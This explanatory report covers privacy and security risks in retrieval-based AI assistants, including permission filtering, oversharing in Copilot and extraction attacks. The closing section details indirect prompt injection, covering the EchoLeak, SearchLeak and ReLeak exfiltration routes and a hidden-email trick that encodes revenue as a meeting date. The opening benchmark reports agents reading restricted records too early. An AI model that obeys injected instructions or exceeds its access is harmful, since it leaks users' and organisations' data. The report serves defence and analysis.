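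Some agents need wide access to do their job, so they have to judge whether a request justifies opening a record. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tests that judgement. On 12 tasks where access depended on authorisation, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra read restricted records too early in 13.9% of runs. Adding a checklist to its instructions reduced this to zero. With so few tasks, the improvement might be luck. Among the models tested, only ByteDance's Doubao-Seed showed a statistically significant improvement after correction for multiple comparisons. Limiting an agent to the records its current user may open removes the need for this judgement.

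### Filtering before and after the search

A system can apply permissions before it picks the best matches or afterwards, and the order matters more than it might seem. Suppose Boris asks about Iraq, and the office's assistant takes the top two results. By closeness to his question, the four documents rank like this:

| Rank | Document | May Boris read it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Iraq report | No |
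| 2 | Restructuring plan | No |
| 3 | Handbook | Yes |
| 4 | China source report | Yes |

If the system filters after the search, it retrieves the Iraq report and the plan, removes both, and returns nothing. If it filters first, it searches only the handbook and the China report and returns those. They may contain little about Iraq, in which case a well-designed system would discard them as poor matches and tell Boris that it found nothing useful.

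If the system filters out restricted documents before it searches, they have no effect on what Boris sees. If it filters them out afterwards, they take up places in the results that other documents would have filled, and he can notice the gap. If he asks about the canteen and gets two passages, then asks whether the China desk will close and gets none, he might reasonably suspect that two restricted documents discuss the closure. By changing one word of the question at a time, he could find out roughly what they are about. A message such as "2 results hidden" would make this easier.

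Late filtering also hides documents that the user is entitled to see. Suppose Boris may read 1% of a large collection, and the system fetches 25 passages before it filters. If permission has nothing to do with topic, the chance that it finds at least one passage for him is:

1 − 0.99^25 ≈ 22%

He would get nothing for the other 78% of his questions, even if the index held a useful passage he was allowed to read. Real permissions follow topics, so he would do better on questions about China and worse on everything else.

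Arceo and Narsing tested late filtering on collections of different sizes, using a system that fetched five times as many passages as it needed. It found all the passages it should have in a collection of 100, but only 10% in a collection of 1,000, 1% in one of 10,000 and 0.2% in one of 50,000. Nothing leaked, but the assistant would have been nearly useless. Databases that apply the filter during the search don't have this problem.

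Fetching text before checking permissions also puts forbidden text into the application's memory, where a bug or a careless log entry can expose it. Liu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Rohith Namboothiri in which systems that filtered after fetching exposed unauthorised passages for 86.1% of queries. That figure probably counts passages that reached the application, since Arceo and Narsing's late filter kept all unauthorised passages from the user.

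The safest place for the filter is in the database. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, compared a filter in application code with one that the database applies as part of the search. In a simulation of 1,000 queries, the application's filter leaked data on two and the database's on none. They built typical programming mistakes into the simulation, so the 0.2% leak rate can't be used to predict how often an office's own code would fail. The comparison still illustrates the advantage of a single filter that every query has to pass through over one that each programmer has to remember to add.

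A few systems ask a language model to decide who may see what. Lorenzo, Drago and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ARBITER* on 389 queries about invented data, and the model decided correctly 85% of the time. According to Liu and colleagues, a simple fixed filter scored slightly higher. A model might help to sort documents that nobody has labelled, but in an office that already has good ACLs, it would replace a reliable check with a less reliable one.

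### Filling the context

Most systems don't check passages again after they pass the filter and enter the context, so a long conversation can contain text the user is no longer allowed to read. If Amira retrieves the Iraq report on Monday and loses her access on Tuesday, its text is still in her saved conversation on Wednesday, and the application sends it to the model again with her next question. Arceo and Narsing list this among the weaknesses of ordinary agent systems and recommend checking permissions at every turn.

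*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that a model can also infer sensitive information from harmless fragments of several documents. Suppose Boris is allowed to read both the travel calendar, which shows Carla visiting the property agent, and the training budget for the China desk, which ends in March. The assistant might connect the two for him without opening the restructuring plan. The review describes systems that check names and other details again before the text reaches the model. This could remove a name that Boris may not see, but it is hard to imagine a rule that would catch the calendar and the budget. Boris could have made the same connection himself, though he probably wouldn't have read both files.

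### Retrieval systems for defence and intelligence

The companies in German's report on secret government work apply the strictest form of the filter by giving each group of users a separate library. Unstructured, Raymond's company, converts files such as classified reports into a searchable form. Arize AI sells software that tests and monitors the retrieval process. Ask Sage provides the screen where people type their questions, and 14,000 teams in 27 US government agencies subscribed to it in April 2026. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform couldn't then search secure outside databases of top-secret files.

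In German's example, an analyst asks how many US warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system searches a private library of recent classified reports and passes what it finds to a commercial model, which runs on secure servers and generates the answer.

Separate libraries remove several of the risks of a shared index. A search of the Iraq library doesn't cover the China library, so China reports can't outrank Iraq reports in the results, and there is no per-passage ACL to lose. The protection then depends on who files documents and who gets access to each library. If somebody puts a China report in the Iraq library by mistake, every Iraq analyst can retrieve it. Carla needs access to both libraries, and a report that concerns both countries has to go into each, which leaves two copies to update or withdraw.

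German writes that Ask Sage's users get answers from restricted data without the model ever "learning" the secrets. This is true of the model's weights as long as nobody trains the model on the documents or on saved answers.

Even if the model doesn't learn the secrets, it processes them in its context, and other parts of the system may keep them for much longer. German says that these systems are "often" set to erase questions and answers when a session ends, so erasure is a setting that an agency has to choose and verify. Monitoring software may need to record some questions and passages to find errors. The library also holds the full text of the secrets, along with their embeddings, so somebody who copies those files gets the secrets whether or not the model has learned them.

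### Recovering text from stored embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that can reveal much of the passage it came from. Given a stolen embedding, a program called Vec2Text guesses the text, computes the guess's embedding, and revises the guess to bring the two embeddings closer. After 10 or 20 rounds, the guess may contain names and places from the original.

Chakraborttii, García Alvarado and colleagues tried this on supposedly deleted records in *Ghost Vectors* (2026). Their attacker had no right to the records and couldn't get them through the search service, but had a copy of the storage, perhaps from a backup. The researchers put 5,000 Wikipedia passages in ChromaDB, a popular database, and deleted 500. Searches no longer returned the 500, but their embeddings were all still in the index file. Such databases link each entry to its neighbours to speed up searching, so they usually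 mark an entry as deleted and leave it in place.

From the embeddings of 98 biographies of living people, the program recovered 25.5% of the names exactly and 46.4% of the places. Some of these could have been lucky guesses based on similar people. In a stricter test, Chakraborttii and colleagues used 50 deleted records whose names and places appeared nowhere in the remaining data, and the program recovered a correct detail from nine of them.

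The program recovered almost nothing from real intensive care notes. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a weak attack rather than to anything about medical notes that makes them safe, because the program had not been trained on doctors' shorthand. An attacker who trained it on suitable text might do much better. If Carla deletes the restructuring plan from the index, she should assume that a technician with last month's backup could still work out some of it.

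Encryption solves most of this. Chakraborttii and colleagues encrypted the embeddings and destroyed the key when they deleted the records, after which the program recovered nothing. Deleting 500 records this way took 2.5 milliseconds and didn't affect answers, because the records were no longer in use. But the key itself must be erased. The small database that ChromaDB uses for its records marks deleted data as free space without wiping it, so a key stored there could survive in the same way as the embeddings.

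### Building permissions into the embeddings

Some researchers have tried to protect the index by including permissions in each embedding, so that an ordinary search finds only permitted passages. In one version, the system adds a block of numbers, called an *anchor*, to every embedding. Each group of users has a different anchor of length M, and the embedding of a question includes the anchor of the asker's group.

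Suppose the ordinary similarity between a question and a passage is s, which lies between −1 and 1. After the system adds the anchors, the similarity becomes:

- (s + M²) / (1 + M²) if the question and the passage have the same anchor
- s / (1 + M²) if they have different anchors

The worst possible match within a group now scores (M² − 1) / (1 + M²), and the best possible match from outside scores 1 / (1 + M²). The first score is higher whenever M² is greater than 2. If M² is 3, for example, every permitted passage scores at least 0.5 and every forbidden one at most 0.25.

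This guarantees the order of the results but doesn't keep forbidden passages off the list. If Boris's group has two passages and the system takes the top three, the third is forbidden. The system would also need a minimum score, between 0.25 and 0.5 in this example.

In *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality*, Nouyep, Puys and Salva (2026) tested several published methods of this kind, including ones that scramble each group's embeddings with a secret rotation. The methods kept the groups' search results well separated, but an attacker who had a few hundred of a group's embeddings in both original and protected form could undo the protection on the rest. With more pairs, the attacker could also create questions that the system would treat as coming from that group. To get the pairs, a user would have to collude with whoever runs the database. That is less plausible in a small office than when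 an outside cloud company runs it.

The protected embeddings can also reveal which group a document belongs to, because each group's embeddings are recognisably different. Someone who can see the database might learn that the group for a secret project has grown by 40 passages this week. An ordinary permission filter gives users the same separation and is easier to inspect, so these methods seem most useful as an addition to it.

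### From a permitted passage to a forbidden one

Some retrieval systems also build a *knowledge graph*, a network of people, places and other things linked by their relationships. The graph helps with questions that no single passage answers. The system finds a starting passage by its similarity to the question, identifies the names in it, and follows their links to related facts.

Thornton (2026), in *Retrieval Pivot Attacks in Hybrid RAG*, shows how following links can get around a permission check. Suppose Boris asks who approves his travel. The search finds the handbook, which he may read and which names Carla as head of both desks. The system then follows the links from Carla, and one leads to "closure of the China desk, 31 March", which came from the restructuring plan. Boris isn't allowed to see that fact, and an ordinary search for passages would not have returned it. This can happen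 without an attack, as long as a permitted and a forbidden document mention the same person.

The system can prevent this by checking permissions at every link it follows, but it first has to determine which permissions apply. The entry for Carla may combine facts from all four documents, so a single ACL for the entry would be too strict or too loose. Each fact needs the ACL of the document it came from, and a fact that appears in both the handbook and the plan should be open to everyone who may read the handbook. These labels also need to be accurate, since Liu and colleagues report that Thornton's defences remained vulnerable when 5–10% of the documents had incorrect labels.

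### Copying a document store by asking questions

The tests of permission filters, deleted embeddings and graph links involved material that the attacker had no right to see. Other studies concern people who may use the documents but not take them away. Amira may read any Iraq report when she needs it, but the office would be alarmed if she left with a copy of all 5,000. A permission check can't prevent this, because it would approve each of her requests.

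*A Systematic Literature Review of Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reports an older experiment in which attackers tested nine open models and 25 customised versions of ChatGPT, and got all of them to reveal text from their documents within two queries. Copying a whole collection takes longer, because an attacker who doesn't know what it contains tends to ask about the same things repeatedly.

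*Connect the Dots* (2026) describes an attack that avoids this repetition. Its example target is a paid assistant that helps customers fix technical faults. The attacker's program maps every product, fault and part that the answers mention, along with the connections between them, and uses the growing map to choose questions about areas it hasn't explored. This program covered more of the collection than programs that asked the assistant to continue its last answer or searched for keywords from that answer.

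This kind of copying may reveal less of the original wording when a system uses a knowledge graph, but it reveals far more about who is connected to whom, as Liu, Zhang and Wang (2025) found in *Exposing Privacy Risks in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. For an intelligence agency, those connections are often more sensitive than the wording. The researchers extracted about 5% of the distinct entries in a healthcare graph with 50 queries and more than 27% with 250. A limit on the number of queries would slow the attack, although a busy analyst might ask 250 questions in a few weeks of ordinary work.

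An office might let the assistant use a document to answer questions but forbid it to quote the document. Liu and colleagues tested a filter that removes any run of eight words that also appears in a protected document. Without protection, the models copied passages of 20 tokens in 64.1–89.1% of tests that searched normally. The filter reduced this to zero. But a program that asked three questions, adjusting each one based on the last answer, still recovered 48.3% of the facts the researchers had targeted, compared with 3.3% after one question.

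Liu and colleagues reviewed 118 papers that propose protections for retrieval systems and found that 51 allowed the attacker only one question. Only 11 let the attacker adapt over several questions, and 16 considered attacks by authorised users. Testing with a single question can miss leaks that emerge over several. If Carla allowed the assistant to use the restructuring plan without quoting it, Boris would probably learn about the closure by the end of a short conversation.

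### Testing whether a document is in the store

In a *membership test*, an attacker who already has a document, or a good idea of what it says, tries to find out whether the system holds it. The presence of someone's record in an addiction clinic's files suggests that the person sought treatment there, even if nobody can read the record.

*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways an attacker can test whether a document is in the retrieval database. The simplest is to ask the assistant whether a given text appears in its context. Another is to give it the start of the document and see whether the answer resembles the rest. A subtler method is to ask ordinary questions that only someone with the document could answer, which makes the attack hard to tell from normal use.

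In one experiment in Liu and colleagues' review, a membership test was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding random noise to the way the system built its index reduced this to 53.6% and lowered accuracy on ordinary questions by 2.6%. Data owners can also use such tests to check whether a company has put their documents in its system without permission.

Filtering before the search protects against most of this without adding noise. If the search excludes the restructuring plan when Boris asks a question, the system's answers are the same whether or not the plan is in the index, so no membership test on them can detect it. Filtering after the search would let him run the test just by counting his results.

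### What the defences cost

A system that first filters out documents the user has no right to see takes only a few milliseconds longer and can give better answers. In one of Arceo and Narsing's tests, the share of relevant passages among the top five results rose from 20% to 43% when the system removed other departments' documents, which had been crowding out documents from the user's own department.

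Protecting documents from people who may use them is much harder, because the assistant has to give them good answers from the same text that it is supposed to protect. Liu and colleagues' review includes these results from separate experiments:

| Defence | Protection | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave out passages that aren't within a safe distance of the question | Less copying from documents | Answer score fell from 0.39 to 0.13 |
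| Replace names and other identifying details | Less personal information in answers | Search found up to 35% fewer of the right passages |
| Block questions that look like attempts at extraction | Stopped the English attempts | 7.5% still leaked in Arabic and 17.5% in Swahili |

The first defence makes the assistant about two thirds worse on that measure, which few offices would accept. Blocking suspicious questions harms performance less, but the Arabic and Swahili results suggest that the filter responded more to familiar phrasing than to intent. That is a serious gap for the Iraq desk, whose analysts presumably ask some questions in Arabic.

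An office could also handle bulk copying by its own staff as it did before it had an assistant, by limiting how much one person can retrieve in a day and investigating unusual patterns. These measures don't make the assistant's answers worse, but they require logs of which documents each person retrieved and someone to read them.

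## When employees have permission to see too much

Even when every check in a retrieval system works as designed, Boris can receive the restructuring plan if somebody saves it in a folder that the whole office can open. The assistant searches with Boris's identity, the plan's access control list allows him to read it, and the plan goes into his context. This is an example of *oversharing*, where permissions let more people read a document than its owner intended.

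Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks for organisations deploying Microsoft 365 Copilot. The company says Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to view, but this protects sensitive data only if those permissions are set correctly.

### How a file ends up open to everyone

Microsoft tells administrators that people overshare when they save files without checking who else can open the folder, or share with large groups because that is easier than listing individuals. SharePoint has a built-in group called "Everyone except external users", which covers the entire staff. Microsoft also blames sharing options that default to everyone, and folders whose permissions don't match those of the site that contains them.

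Old access also tends to pile up. Petri's *Copilot Didn’t Overshare Your Data. Your Permissions Did* describes links that anyone can open and that never expire, because nobody set an expiry date. It also says that people who change jobs keep their old permissions "for a while" to finish things off, and the IT department then forgets to remove them. If Boris worked in the planning team two years ago, he may still belong to the group that can read its files.

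None of these mistakes stops anyone from working. Carla can still open her plan, so she has no reason to check who else can.

### The joke and the evidence

In a fictional sketch, Copilot finds Brenda's layoff in a restructuring file. A character says Copilot can reach every file on the company's SharePoint site, which John calls a comic exaggeration. In reality, Copilot could have used the file only if Brenda had permission to view it or some other check had failed.

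There is less evidence of real cases than the publicity suggests. Michael Bargury of Zenity told John of many such cases but named no companies and gave no details. Petri's story of a finance analyst who asks about pay trends and gets a spreadsheet of bonuses is also an illustration. Most of the other evidence comes from surveys in which IT staff report such incidents.

### What an assistant changes

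Bargury argues that permission systems "were built for humans" and relied on the effort of searching to deter the curious. An employee could often find colleagues' salaries on a badly managed network, but it might take hours of opening files, and most people wouldn't spend the time. An assistant can do the same search in seconds. Redmond (2026) makes a similar point in *Microsoft Copilot Implementation To Dos in Late 2026*, saying that security before Copilot came from obscurity rather than planning. More than 30 million people now have paid Copilot licences.

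Poireault (2026) reports in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools* that Toni Frankola, who runs the software company Syskit, thinks accidental access to sensitive files was also less likely when files were harder to find. Frankola says an assistant can now bring up files that somebody shared broadly years ago.

Others argue that the assistant only exposes permissions that were already too broad. Petri argues that Copilot "does not bypass security; it reflects it", and that companies are wrong to treat oversharing as an AI problem. EPC Group, a consultancy, says an organisation is "exactly as exposed the day before you deploy as the day after". Simon Azzopardi, the head of CoreView, which sells tools for managing Microsoft 365, also says the risk was always there (Palmer, 2026, *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns*).

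If Carla has shared the plan with everyone by mistake, Boris could open it even without an assistant, but he would first have to suspect that it existed and think of the right words to search for. He would also know that he was prying. If he instead asks an assistant for help with his goals for the spring, the search finds the plan because it mentions the China desk, and Boris learns about the closure without having looked for it.

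Some invented numbers make the difference clearer. Say 200 people can open the plan, and without an assistant each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of coming across it in a given month. The chance that at least one of them does is:

1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^200 ≈ 10%

If the assistant raises each person's chance to 1 in 50, the result is:

1 − (1 − 1/50)^200 ≈ 98%

The friction argument is right about urgency, because a mistake that Carla would probably have had months to notice now becomes a leak within weeks. But the risk also grows with time without the assistant, and the chance that somebody finds the plan within a year is about 70%. The opposing view is right that the repair is to correct the plan's permissions, which protects it from both the assistant and nosy colleagues. Switching off the assistant only slows the colleagues down.

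Yet Petri itself advises IT departments to block Copilot from the most sensitive sites first and clean up the permissions afterwards, which would make little sense if Copilot added no risk.

### How much company data is overshared

Nearly all the published figures come from companies that sell software for finding or fixing oversharing. Varonis scanned files at 1,000 organisations for its *State of Data Security Report* (2025), and Concentric AI scanned files at a selection of its customers for its *Data Risk Report* (2025). Syskit and ShareGate, which both sell management tools, surveyed IT staff. Data Centre Solutions reported ShareGate's results.

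| Source | Method | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Varonis | Scans of 1,000 organisations | 90% had sensitive files that every employee could reach through Copilot |
| Concentric AI | Scans of customers' files, January to June 2025 | 57% of records shared with the whole organisation contained sensitive information |
| Syskit, in Poireault | Survey of 327 IT and security decision-makers in the US and UK | 41% left SharePoint sites open to all staff |
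| ShareGate, in Data Centre Solutions | Survey of more than 850 IT and security leaders | 29% said AI tools had unintentionally surfaced sensitive data |

The Varonis scans came from the company's data risk assessments, according to *AI is a Ticking Time Bomb for Your Data* (Varonis, 2025). Varonis offers these free to potential customers, so the sample probably includes many organisations that already suspected a problem. An organisation also counts towards the 90% whether it has exposed ten files or ten million, although Varonis reports an average of more than 25,000 exposed folders.

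Concentric AI's 57% means that over half of the records open to everyone were sensitive, not that everyone could open over half of the sensitive records. The company also left out values below 1,000 because it assumed customers had already fixed those problems, which raises its averages. It reports that Copilot accessed almost three million sensitive records per customer in six months. The same customers averaged just over 3,000 interactions with Copilot, which works out to roughly a thousand sensitive records per interaction. Nobody reads that many records per question, so "accessed" must mean something much looser than "shown to a user".

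Another figure is that 16% of business-critical data is overshared. It appears in Petri and in *2026 Microsoft Copilot Security Concerns Explained* (Stone, 2025), an article on Concentric AI's website. Both credit the company's research, but its report on the first half of 2025 doesn't contain the figure.

The surveys have the opposite weakness, since they measure what IT staff know or are willing to admit. In ShareGate's survey, 93% were confident that their controls were ready for AI, presumably including many of the 29% who had already had an exposure. HR records featured in 30% of those exposures, which would be about 9% of all the organisations surveyed. The question was about data that the AI tools should not have reached, so the answers don't show how often the wrong employee read it. *Over 75% of Organizations Experience Microsoft 365 Governance Issues* (Muncaster, 2026) gives more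 direct figures from ShareGate's later report. In one year, 77% of organisations had some kind of incident, and in 26% of those, sensitive content reached the wrong people, which is one organisation in five. These incidents did not necessarily involve an AI tool.

I would be surprised if oversharing turned out to be rare, but none of these numbers measures how many of the documents Boris can open were shared with him by mistake. A scanner can find a file that contains bank details and is open to all staff, but it can't determine whether the owner intended that. The office could estimate the rate of oversharing by picking 100 documents at random from those Boris can open and asking their owners whether he should have access. If none of the 100 was overshared, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3%, or 3,000 documents in a collection of 100,000.

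### Secrets spread across several permitted documents

Correct permissions don't prevent every leak of this kind, because documents that are harmless individually can reveal a secret together. Boris already has two clues to the closure: Carla's visit to the property agent, listed in the travel calendar, and the end of the China desk's training budget. A furniture order for extra seats at the Iraq desk in April would give him a third, if he is allowed to read it.

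Say Boris starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that his desk will close, which is odds of 1 to 19. If each document is four times as likely to exist when a closure is planned as when it isn't, and the clues are independent, each one multiplies the odds by four:

| Documents combined | Odds of closure | Probability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| One | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| Two | 16 to 19 | 46% |
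| Three | 64 to 19 | 77% |

No single document raises his estimate of the chance of closure above 17%, but the three together make it more likely than not. An ACL can't prevent this because it records who may read each document, and only the combination reveals the secret. Checking permissions for every recipient, as Bhatt and colleagues propose, would also let this answer through. No one could write permissions for every combination either, because a collection of 10,000 documents contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion sets of three.

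The friction argument is strongest here, because hardly anyone would read a furniture order and see why it mattered. An assistant that retrieves all three documents for a question about next spring makes the connection much easier to see, and Carla has no faulty permission to correct. She could restrict one document, which would leave Boris at 46%, but people who need the calendar or the budget would lose access to it. It would be easier to keep traces of the closure out of shared files from the start, for example by booking the property agent in a private calendar.

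### Labels and data-loss-prevention rules

For secrets that do sit in one document, an office can add a second check that doesn't depend on the ACL. It can give a file or email a *sensitivity label*, a tag such as "Confidential", and an administrator can write a data-loss-prevention (DLP) rule that keeps Copilot from processing anything with that label.

If Carla had labelled the plan before it landed in the open folder, such a rule would stop the assistant from summarising it for Boris. He could still open the file himself, so the rule brings back that extra effort without correcting the permissions. A rule that covers the whole office would also stop Carla's assistant from helping her with her own plan.

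The label has no effect without the rule. Bertram (2026), in *Stop Copilot Summarizing Confidential Files with Purview DLP*, advises administrators to check which rights a label grants and whether any DLP rule applies it to Copilot, since the label's name shows neither. Bertram also warns that citations, titles and files uploaded with a prompt can still leak. Boris could learn a good deal from a title alone, such as "Restructuring Final V3".

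Microsoft 365 for IT Pros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes a test of a working rule for confidential messages. The author sent a message labeled Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot withheld the contents but said it had found an internal reference, which confirms that the project exists.

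Many files have no label. Varonis found labelled files at only one company in ten. Microsoft plans a control for Cowork, one of its Copilot tools, that would exclude files and emails that have no label but are already classified as sensitive. Windows Forum's *Microsoft Purview Plans to Exclude Unlabeled Sensitive Files and Emails* (2026) gives January 2027 as the estimated release.

Language models are unreliable at supplying the labels. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) tested a system in which a fixed program enforces the access policy and a language model labels the documents. The program followed the policy, but with the model's labels, agreement with the correct access lists fell as low as 23%. Repeating the same labelling changed between 13 and 124 of 2,520 access decisions. In a test based on US health privacy law, the most accurate version still permitted 11 of 20 prohibited disclosures.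 A model can usefully suggest labels, but a person has to check the important ones.

### The February 2026 Copilot fault

In early 2026 the second check failed in Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which summarised emails labelled confidential even though customers had DLP rules to prevent it. Microsoft blamed a "code issue" that affected users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders appear to have been unaffected. According to Microsoft 365 for IT Pros, customers reported the fault on 21 January, Microsoft issued an advisory on 3 February, and a fix was rolling out by 10 February.

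The fault let Copilot read emails whose labels should have blocked it, but it did not expose one employee's emails to another. Microsoft told ITPro that the fault gave nobody access to information they weren't already authorised to see, and the location of the emails supports this. Carla's Sent Items and Drafts contain messages she wrote, and Copilot summarised them for her, not for Boris.

Microsoft also said that its data protection policies "remained intact", which is harder to accept because customers' settings, though unchanged, had no effect on two folders. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* argues that the user's clearance was irrelevant, because the rules existed to keep the AI away from the emails. This matters because a summary of a confidential email can end up in a saved chat, or in a draft that Carla sends without noticing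 where a sentence came from. The number of customers and emails affected is unknown, since the public incident notices that TechInformed examined don't give either figure.

An administrator who read through the settings would have found nothing wrong. The Project Bunny test takes a few minutes and would have caught the fault if somebody had run it on each mail folder.

### Remedies and their limits

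The most direct remedy is an *access review*, in which the owner of each site checks who can open it and removes anyone who shouldn't have access. Only 43% of the organisations in Syskit's survey had completed a thorough review before they deployed an AI tool. EPC Group, which is not a neutral source, estimates that a review takes 8 to 16 weeks for a whole organisation and six months in the worst cases.

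Microsoft's software can list the sites to review. Some of the reports in its 2024 guidance cover only the last 28 days of sharing, so they would miss a folder opened to everyone in 2021, but Microsoft also offers reports on current permissions. In November, Microsoft (2026) announced the general release of an assistant that administrators can ask to find overshared sites. All of these tools will list the handbook along with the restructuring plan, because both are open to everyone, so a person who knows the files has to tell them apart. That person may have left the organization, and in Syskit's survey, 47% named sites and groups without an owner as a key concern.

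During the review, the office can restrict what the assistant searches. Restricted SharePoint Search limits Copilot to a chosen list of sites, and Microsoft suggests choosing up to 100 low-risk sites. Microsoft recommends this feature to companies that haven't yet put their data in order. Syskit's *Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot* advises against ever using it and treats everything short of proper permissions as a "band-aid" or a refinement. That advice seems too strict for a temporary measure, though an assistant that can search only 100 sites will disappoint people in a large company.

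Restricted Content Discovery instead hides chosen sites from Copilot, while users keep their access. It suits sites that the office knows are sensitive, such as those for HR or legal matters. It won't help if the plan is on a site that the office doesn't think is sensitive. For a site that should be closed, Microsoft's Restricted Access Control blocks everyone outside a named group, whether they use Copilot or open the files themselves.

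Expiring links limit access that people grant and then forget to remove. If Carla sends the wrong person a link to the plan that expires after 30 days, that person can't use it after that. Colleagues who still need the file will have to ask for it again. Microsoft also suggests changing the default link so that it works only for named people instead of the whole company. Neither setting affects access that comes through a group or a folder.

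People make new permission mistakes as they create folders and links, so EPC Group recommends a new assessment every 30 days. A folder opened to everyone the day after one assessment would stay open until the next. In the invented office, with the assistant running, somebody found the plan within a month 98% of the time.

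## How an outsider can use the assistant's access to take data

An outsider with no account on an office's systems could use the assistant to get the restructuring plan, even if the office has closed its open folders and corrected every access control list. When an employee asks the assistant a question, it searches with her access. The search may return an email from a stranger, and the model may follow instructions in that email, such as a request to look up the plan. The permission check approves this second search because the employee is allowed to read the plan, and the check doesn't cover where the request came from.

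An outsider can take data through an *indirect prompt injection*, in which the assistant reads instructions hidden in an email, page or file and follows them. This works because everything in the context reaches the model as one long text, and the model can't reliably distinguish the parts it should follow from the rest. Adir Gruss, a founder of Aim Security, calls it a basic design flaw that agents use trusted and untrusted data "in the same 'thought process'" (quoted in Goldman, 2025, *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*).

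### The three conditions

Willison (2025) uses the name "lethal trifecta" for the three conditions that make this kind of theft possible:

- The system can read private data.
- It also reads text that an attacker may have written.
- It has an *outbound channel*, which is any path by which its output reaches someone other than the user.

Carla's assistant meets all three conditions if it can search her files, read her inbox and send email. Removing any one of them would stop the theft, but the assistant needs private data to help much with her work, and Carla needs to receive mail from strangers. The remaining option is to restrict how the assistant can send data out, and some of those channels are easy to overlook. For example, when an answer includes an image from the web, the browser requests it from the address in the answer. If that address contains a line from one of Carla's emails,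 the server's owner receives the line without Carla clicking anything.

### EchoLeak, SearchLeak and ReLeak

Security companies have shown several times that Microsoft 365 Copilot met all three conditions. Microsoft has fixed the flaws in the table.

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak | ReLeak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosed | June 2025 | June 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| Found by | Aim Security | Varonis | Cato AI Labs |
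| Source of the instructions | An email | A link | An email |
| What the victim had to do | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Click the link | Ask Copilot an ordinary question |
| How the data left | An image request through a Microsoft service | An image request through Bing | An image request through Bing, a link in a saved file, or code that Copilot ran |
| Known real attacks | None | None reported | None |

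In EchoLeak, the victim didn't have to open the attacker's email. According to Zenity Labs' *EchoLeak*, when the user asks Copilot about earnings reports, say, Copilot retrieves the attacker's email along with the company's real figures. This account is more precise than Goldman's article, which describes Copilot as scanning email in the background. Such attacks are usually called "zero-click" because nobody clicks on the attacker's message, but somebody still has to use Copilot.

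Copilot treated the text of the email as instructions. The page that displayed its answers restricted where images could come from but allowed them from Microsoft's own services, including Teams and SharePoint, according to SiliconANGLE's *Aim Security details first known AI zero-click exploit targeting Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025). The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how one of these services then made the request that carried the data out.

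Aim found the flaw in January 2025. Microsoft tried a fix in April, discovered related problems in May and finished the fix before the disclosure in June. Gruss told Goldman that five months was a very long time for a fix, and that the delay was partly because the problem was new.

SearchLeak required the user to click a link to a genuine Microsoft site. ThaiCERT's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Vulnerability Could Allow Data Theft Through a Link Click* (2026) warned that phishing filters might miss the link because the site was genuine. Copilot's search page treated text in the link as though the user had typed it. The page also trusted Bing, which fetched an image from the attacker's address.

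Taler (2026) demonstrated the attack in *SearchLeak* by stealing the subject line of an email, which can be enough to reveal a one-time security code. Taler says the attacker "effectively inherits the victim's access", so oversharing within an organisation increases what an outsider can take. If a restructuring plan is in a folder open to all employees, a click by any one of them could expose it.

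Simonovich (2026), in *ReLeak*, disclosed three more attacks that start with an email. In each one, an ordinary request to Copilot was enough to set off the leak, as Pixel Magazine's *Três ataques zero-click ao Microsoft 365 Copilot já foram corrigidos* (2026) reports. Faisal (2026), in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*, describes the routes by which the data left:

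- Copilot placed data in the address of an image, and Bing fetched the image. Microsoft patched this on 15 November.
- Copilot saved a document with a link that contained the data, and a Microsoft background service later opened the link. Microsoft patched this on 11 November.
- Copilot ran code that sent data directly to an outside server. Microsoft rated this flaw critical and patched it on 17 September.

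Microsoft's documentation described the environment that runs this code as closed to outbound traffic, but the block failed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026).

Each new ability Microsoft gave Copilot also gave attackers another possible way to get data out, and old routes weren't fully closed. After SearchLeak, Taler advised organisations to review every trusted site that fetches user-supplied addresses. Within about two months, Cato had reported another leak through Bing, although the two attacks may have used different parts of it. The Cato researchers, who had also found EchoLeak, wrote that "too little progress has been made". TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* describes CoSnitch, a further set of Copilot flaws that Varonis had disclosed in August.

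No real attack using EchoLeak is known, but victims would have had little to report. In Aim's demonstration, users and administrators saw no sign of the attack, and Copilot hid the source of its instructions. Microsoft is better placed to look for attacks because much of the data would have passed through its services. It said it had found no evidence of anyone using EchoLeak.

### A meeting on 7 May

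An attacker doesn't need a software flaw if the user is willing to send the data. Bhatt and colleagues give an example, which goes as follows with Boris as the attacker and Carla as the victim:

1. Boris emails Carla to suggest a meeting and asks her to pick a day. Hidden text in the email asks for Project X's revenue in millions, with that number as the date of the meeting.
2. Carla asks the assistant to draft a reply to Boris.
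3. The assistant searches her mailbox, using both her request and his email, and finds that Project X's revenue is $7 million.
4. It drafts a friendly reply that proposes 7th May.
5. Carla reads the draft and sends it, and Boris learns the revenue.

Carla has reviewed every word of the reply and may even know the revenue figure, but she has no reason to connect it with a date. Her review can spoil the attack only by luck. If she is busy on 7 May and changes the date to the 9th, for example, Boris gets the wrong number and doesn't know it.

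Data-loss-prevention software would also miss it, because an office can't block every email that contains a date. Even if the reply stated the revenue openly, the software couldn't determine whether Boris was allowed to see it.

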